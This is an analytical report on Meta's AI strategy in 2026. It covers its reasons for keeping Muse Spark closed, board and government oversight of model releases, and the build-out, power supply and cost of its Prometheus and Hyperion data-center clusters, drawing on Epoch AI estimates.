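Safety might be a reason to keep a model closed, because a model can be safe enough to host but not safe enough to give away. After people download a model, its maker can no longer monitor how they use it or add a new filter. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes how the company relied on monitoring live traffic and building guardrails into its products to protect Muse Spark.

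Yet Meta did not identify any such danger in Muse Spark. It reported strong safeguards in every risk category it had measured, and found that the model lacked the autonomy to escape human control. Six months later, Meta published the weights of a newer version after more safety training. That training could explain a delay, but it is hard to see why the April model's weights would have been too dangerous to release at all if the October model's were not.

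Competition fits the sequence of releases better. Zuckerberg had raised competition with investors in July 2025, and in his essay he put a high value on even a two-month lead. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 only after launching 1.3, with which it claimed to have caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). Giving away an older model costs Meta little and puts pressure on labs that charge for similar ones. Constellation Research argued that Meta could do this indefinitely because it makes its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling models.

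Revenue became a better explanation during 2026. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that open releases did not hurt Meta's sales because Meta wasn't selling access to its models. Since July 2026 it has had a growing business that open releases could hurt. Meta now sells developers access to Muse Spark, a coding tool, an image generator and a transcription service. In September it launched a platform to help businesses use AI and hired Chirantan Desai to run it, as Meta (2026) announced. A business that runs downloaded weights on its own computers doesn't need to pay Meta for access.

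Meta also loses data when people run its models elsewhere. According to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, Meta offers a discount on the hosted version of Muse Spark 1.2 to customers who let it train on their prompts and the model's responses. The discount suggests that this data is valuable to Meta.

Still, revenue can't fully explain Meta's decision in April to offer its API only to selected partners and let everyone else use the model for free. *Life After Llama* describes the partner program as preparation for competing for business customers, so Meta may have been protecting sales it expected to make later. Zuckerberg has also attacked other labs' prices as "very extreme", and Meta can subsidize its own prices with advertising revenue. The desire to stay competitive was probably the main reason Meta kept Muse Spark closed, while revenue helps explain why it attached commercial conditions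 when it opened a later version.

### Keeping models "for themselves"

In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that "the most dangerous scenario" would be leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". He feared that a lab that did this, even in the name of safety, would end up with a superintelligence that no other system could check.

How far Meta is doing what Zuckerberg warned about depends on what counts as keeping a model. A lab that uses a model only internally is clearly keeping it, but one that sells access through an API is not, because its customers can use the model to start a competing business or find vulnerabilities in their own software. By that standard, Zuckerberg's warning doesn't apply to Muse Wonder or to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

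Customers who rent a model have much less control over it than people who hold its weights. The provider can raise the price, change how the model behaves or cut a customer off. If superintelligent agents are supposed to keep powerful institutions in check, it matters whether one of those institutions can switch them off. This objection applies to Meta's best models but not to Muse Spark Open.

Like any lab, Meta also has models that no outsider can use between training and release. Zuckerberg did not say how long this period can last before it becomes dangerous, and he did not promise to release the self-improving systems that he thinks labs need to stay competitive. If Meta built a strong self-improving system and kept it internal, the company would be in the position he warned about.

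Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's April 2026 rules for managing catastrophic risk, commits Meta to assess the dangers of using its models internally. It commits Meta to give authorities a summary only "as appropriate", so outsiders might not know what the company finds.

### The board's role

Under those April rules, executives decided what to release. Meta had written the first version in line with voluntary commitments it signed in May 2024. The second version covers three areas of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Staff test a model before and after adding safeguards, and judge whether it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. They must consider how Meta plans to release it. The same standards apply whether Meta publishes the weights, sells access or uses the model only in its own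 products.

Either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk could then approve the model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. Wang, the chief AI officer, supervises the director and runs the lab that builds the models, so he had a strong interest in releasing the models whose safety he was judging. The board's role was to oversee compliance in general.

In August, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He announced that Meta was giving its independent board the power to approve the company's safety criteria and review whether each release met them. This would take the final say over the criteria away from the people rushing to release models. Zuckerberg urged other labs to do something similar.

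However, he didn't say whether the board would review a model before its release or whether it could stop the release. The board could object that a release was unsafe, but he didn't extend its power to models that Meta uses only internally, so it apparently couldn't object if Meta kept a dangerous model to itself.

The board's independence is also limited, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and so decides who sits on it. He acknowledged that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", but replied that the chief executives of all frontier labs have extensive authority over releases.

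In October 2026, Meta changed its charter to create shares without votes, which it can use to raise money or pay employees without diluting Zuckerberg's control. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), Chan Zuckerberg holding companies with about 56.1% of the votes approved the change by written consent, so no other shareholder could have blocked it. A committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended the change. Directors who might one day resist Zuckerberg over a model will now depend on his votes to keep their seats for longer.

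Muse Spark Open gave Meta an early chance to show how the new arrangement works. Meta announced that the model met the release thresholds of its "Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and published results in a model card, which describes the model and its tests. It had not yet published the full evaluation report, which matters because nobody can recall open weights if the report reveals a problem. Meta did not mention the board in the announcement, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published any criteria that the board approved or any review of a release.

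Government reviewers could provide a check that doesn't depend on Zuckerberg's votes. In June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its models for federal review, according to New York Times reporting cited in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zuckerberg was willing to share unfinished models with the government, but he opposed "a rigid process and review timeline", arguing that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. Officials would see Meta's models earlier under his plan, but Meta would not have to wait for their approval.

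## The Prometheus and Hyperion clusters, promised and built

Zuckerberg's plan to give billions of people a superintelligent agent depends on an enormous amount of computing power. Two weeks before his letter on personal superintelligence, he announced that Meta would get it from two clusters, Prometheus and Hyperion. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked so they can work on one training job. By the autumn of 2026, Prometheus had trained Meta's best models but was drawing well under a gigawatt, and Hyperion had not started running.

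### The announcement of July 14, 2025

Zuckerberg wrote on Meta's social network Threads that the company was building several clusters of more than a gigawatt. "We're calling the first one Prometheus and it's coming online in '26," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025). Hyperion would "scale up to 5GW over several years", and more clusters would follow. TweakTown's *Zuckerberg confirms multiple GW AI clusters* quotes most of the post, including a promise to invest "hundreds of billions of dollars" in computing power. Zuckerberg said Meta could fund this from its business.

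Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta was "on track to be the first lab to bring a 1GW+ supercluster online", as quoted in TechRadar's *Meta unveils new plans for multi-gigawatt datacenter clusters the size of Manhattan*. He credited this forecast to SemiAnalysis, a research newsletter on chips and data centers. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) had described Prometheus there three days earlier.

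Zuckerberg gave a year for Prometheus and a size for Hyperion, but no exact size for Prometheus or date for Hyperion. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company planned for Hyperion to reach 2 GW by 2030 and expand from there, according to ETCentric's *Meta Power Play Includes Data Centers of Up to 5 Gigawatts*.

### How to measure a data center from above

A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for around a million American homes. Companies often don't say whether they mean IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment, or total facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large AI data centers, assumes that a site's peak total power is 1.2 times its IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others, unless it has better evidence.

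Neither quantity measures how much computing a site can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI therefore also counts H100-equivalents, dividing a site's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of a single Nvidia H100, which is about 2 quadrillion. The H100 was a standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024. Real training runs achieve less than the chips' peak performance.

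Meta doesn't publish a running total of its capacity, so the best public figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group estimates capacity from cooling equipment. AI chips produce so much heat that most sites need large cooling units outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, size and number of fans. It multiplies that by the number of units, then subtracts the heat from other equipment. Where it can, it checks the result against building permits, company statements, chip counts and drone video.

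The method's accuracy has varied widely. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, Epoch AI's estimate almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. But it made a large error at a Microsoft site, which it credited with 1.5 GW after mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

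### Tents and gas turbines in Ohio

Prometheus is spread across a business park in New Albany, Ohio, where Meta has run data centers for years. The site handled ordinary web traffic before Meta adapted it for AI. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* counts 27 buildings there. Some are conventional data centers, some belong to the data center operators QTS and Vantage, and 18 are weatherproof tents.

Meta used tents to save time. According to Patel and colleagues, Zuckerberg was following the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had built a large site in Memphis unusually fast. Meta put prefabricated power and cooling modules into very light structures and left out the usual backup diesel generators. Patel and colleagues thought Meta might have to shut down some work on the hottest summer days. That risk is reasonable for training, since a job can resume from its last saved state, but not for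 Instagram, which has to stay online.

The local grid could not supply enough electricity either, so Meta turned to gas. The Williams Companies, a Tulsa pipeline firm, is building two 200 MW plants at the site, Socrates South and Socrates North. The agreement runs for ten years, according to Cleanview. A third plant, Socrates the Younger, is to produce up to 250 MW. Each plant serves six tents.

Powering the tents has been harder than building them. On August 31, 2026, all twelve tents at the northern end looked complete, but none was running because the power plant for each group of six was not ready. At the southern end, an infrared drone video showed hot air leaving four of six tents, while turbines with about 69% of the plant's capacity were operating. The last six tents may not start running until July 2028, a date Epoch AI considers conservative.

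### Is Prometheus a gigawatt cluster?

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for Prometheus. The last two columns are this report's own calculations of total facility power.

| Date | Status | IT power | H100-equivalents | Total power with 20% overhead | Total power with 40% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | Observed | 76 MW | 87,000 | 91 MW | 106 MW |
| January 18, 2026 | Observed | 368 MW | 419,000 | 442 MW | 515 MW |
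| August 31, 2026 | Observed | 471 MW | 536,000 | 565 MW | 659 MW |
| November 30, 2026 | Projected | 676 MW | 770,000 | 811 MW | 946 MW |
| January 15, 2027 | Projected | 740 MW | 843,000 | 888 MW | 1,036 MW |
| April 15, 2027 | Projected | 804 MW | 916,000 | 965 MW | 1,126 MW |
| July 14, 2027 | Projected | 868 MW | 989,000 | 1,042 MW | 1,215 MW |
| July 1, 2028 | Projected | 1,022 MW | 1,164,000 | 1,226 MW | 1,431 MW |

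Zuckerberg kept his promise to bring Prometheus online in 2026. Parts of it were running in the autumn of 2025, and Meta trained Muse Wonder there. But it had not reached a gigawatt by August 2026, and on these projections it won't by the end of the year under any of the definitions. It would pass a gigawatt of IT power in July 2028. It would pass a gigawatt of total power in July 2027 if overhead is 20%, or in January 2027 if overhead is 40%.

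Epoch AI's figure for November 30 depends on both Socrates plants running at full capacity by then. Its latest evidence is drone imagery from September 8, which showed turbines operating at Socrates South and a full set installed but idle at Socrates North. The figure could also be too low. If the true value were 1.4 times the estimate, Prometheus would have 946 MW of IT power and well over a gigawatt in total, so a gigawatt in 2026 is possible but unlikely.

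Meta was not the first to build a gigawatt data center. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026, and xAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW. Adding 20% for overhead puts both above a gigawatt of total power. Prometheus did at one point have the most computing capacity of any site, according to *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026). The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

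The delay surprised outsiders too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Prometheus would pass a gigawatt of total power in May 2026. That month, Epoch AI estimated that the cluster had 368 MW of IT power, or roughly half a gigawatt in total.

### Running hundreds of thousands of chips as one machine

In October 2026, four Meta engineers reported in *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) that the cluster's first phase was complete and contained hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI training. Meta plans to have about one million.

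A million GPUs is far more than a million H100-equivalents, because each new chip has several times the computing power of an H100. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's own power draw by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and other IT equipment. Nvidia's recent chips draw at least a kilowatt each, so a million of them would need at least 1.7 GW of IT power, which is more than Epoch AI projects for the site. That would fit Zuckerberg's description of Prometheus as the first of several "multi-GW" clusters, but it would mean Meta is planning more capacity than Epoch AI has found evidence for.

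Chips fail often in clusters this large, and a fault in one server can slow or stop an entire job. While training Muse Wonder, Meta had one interruption for roughly every 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job using 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. Meta still spent more than 85% of pre-training time and more than 90% of reinforcement learning time on useful work.

Meta has since raised the interval between interruptions to more than 54,000 GPU-hours. But if interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a job on a million GPUs would stop about every three minutes. Meta would need to make its hardware much more reliable, or get better at working around faults, before it could use all of Prometheus for a single training run.

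### Hyperion waits for power

Meta is building Hyperion at Holly Ridge in northeastern Louisiana, on a plot of farmland more than three times the size of Central Park. Land clearing began in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* put the site's operating capacity at zero in an update on November 27, 2026.

Satellite images from September 19 showed nine buildings at different stages of construction. The first three were complete, and their cooling was almost fully installed. Buildings 5, 6 and 7 had all or most of their roofs, and work on their cooling was under way or almost finished. Buildings 4 and 8 were still going up, and only the outline of the ninth was visible.

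Epoch AI nevertheless doesn't expect Hyperion to have its first substantial capacity, 1,117 MW of IT power, until the end of 2028. It bases that date on when Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, expects to finish two gas plants with a combined 1,508 MW beside the campus. A third plant nearby would bring the total to 2,064 MW at the end of 2029. Some buildings could open earlier if Entergy can supply them from its existing grid.

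These dates are later than the forecasts from 2025. Patel and colleagues had expected more than 1.5 GW of IT power by the end of 2027, which would have made Hyperion the largest campus in the world. Epoch AI had expected the first phase to open in January 2028. Meta's own target of 2 GW by 2030 still looks achievable. The 5 GW that Zuckerberg announced is much further off, since 2,064 MW of IT power comes to only about 2.5 GW in total with a 20% overhead. Meta would have to double the site again to reach 5 GW, though Zuckerberg's timeline of "several years" leaves plenty of time.

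Epoch AI projects that the finished Hyperion site will have the computing capacity of 5.2 million H100s, about ten times what Prometheus had in August 2026, with a little over four times the IT power. Capacity would grow faster than power because Meta should be able to buy more efficient chips by then.

In January 2026 Zuckerberg made a larger promise. He announced Meta Compute, an initiative under the company's most senior executives, and wrote that Meta planned to build "tens of gigawatts this decade" (Fortune, 2026). The analyst Patrick Moorhead called the announcement "kind of a head scratcher" because Meta was already building on a huge scale (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI projects that Prometheus and Hyperion together will have about 3.1 GW of IT power at the end of 2029. All 99 AI data centers it covered in summer 2026 had 15.7 GW between them. To keep its promise, Meta would need many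 more sites, and they would have to get power much faster than Hyperion has.

### What Hyperion means for its neighbors

Hyperion's budget has grown from $10 billion to $50 billion, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*, and Meta expects the project to bring in large local tax revenues. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta's Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* that it had brought bonuses for teachers, but also evictions.

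The site's electricity use affects people over a much wider area. Meta is funding ten gas-fired plants, according to The Next Web, which called them a meaningful addition to Louisiana's generating capacity. The company has also committed to renewable energy and batteries, and is considering nuclear power in the longer term. Consumer advocates have struggled to check how much power and water the site will need because nondisclosure agreements cover the relevant documents.

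A 5 GW site filled with chips would cost more than $50 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. At that rate, Hyperion would cost $78 billion at the size projected for 2029. If Zuckerberg's 5 GW refers to IT power, the full site would cost about $190 billion.

### How Meta pays

Meta expected capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, mostly data centers and chips) of $70 billion to $72 billion in 2025, according to Longport's *Meta Platforms (META) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). For 2026 it expects to spend about twice as much, $135 billion to $145 billion, according to Gerut's October report, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). S&P Global's Melissa Otto expected infrastructure spending across the technology industry to rise from $790 billion in 2026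 to $1.2 trillion in 2027.

Some of Hyperion's cost falls outside these figures. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80% of the venture, which is paying for about $27 billion of buildings and long-lived equipment. Meta avoids much of the upfront cost by renting the campus from the venture, but it has guaranteed part of the property's value in case it leaves early.

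Meta's advertising business no longer covers all the remaining spending. The company's free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to negative $2.1 billion a year later.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations (calculated) | $30.0 billion | $32.8 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
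| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Operations brought in more cash than a year earlier, so the whole decline came from capital expenditure, which rose by $15.5 billion.

Operating income dropped 37%, to $13 billion, largely because of a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users. Gerut calculated that operating income would have been $22.9 billion without that charge, about 12% more than a year earlier. A New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, and Meta plans to appeal. These legal costs, though unrelated to AI, could leave Meta with less money for data centers.

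AI spending affects profit more slowly, because companies spread the cost of buildings and chips over several years. But the effect was already visible. Even without the legal charge, Meta's costs would have risen about 36%, while revenue rose 26%.

### Was it right to build early?

Zuckerberg was willing to risk wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars rather than be caught unprepared, partly because Meta's existing business could use any spare computing power. He told investors in October 2025 that, in the worst case, Meta would slow construction until it needed all the capacity it had built.

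The fallback looks plausible so far. In the third quarter of 2026 Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta credits AI with some of this growth, but its results don't show how much came from the extra chips, or whether ads could make profitable use of several more gigawatts. Meta's capital expenditure for 2025 and 2026 is between $205 billion and $217 billion, so the company has already spent about as much as Zuckerberg was willing to risk. Not all of that was for superintelligence, but most of Hyperion has yet to be built.

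He also argues as if computing power kept its value while Meta waits. Buildings and power plants last for decades, but chips quickly become outdated. On Epoch AI's estimates, each H100-equivalent costs about $33,000 at Prometheus and will cost about $15,000 at Hyperion, assuming the cost per watt stays the same. Meta therefore pays more than twice as much for computing power by buying it a few years early. That may be worthwhile if the chips help it train better models now, as they did with Muse Wonder, but it is a lot to pay for chips that are only a precaution.

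The case is much stronger for electricity. Finished tents at Prometheus have stood idle for lack of power, and Hyperion's buildings may be finished long before its gas plants. Meta could secure land and power early, then wait to buy most of the chips until it needs them. This would protect Meta against being caught unprepared, and would require perhaps a third of the full cost, since servers and networking account for the rest.

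If superintelligence were ready by mid-2028, the end of the period Zuckerberg told Meta to plan for, Hyperion would still lack its first gas plants, according to Epoch AI's current projections. Meta would have to rely on Prometheus and whatever capacity it could rent.
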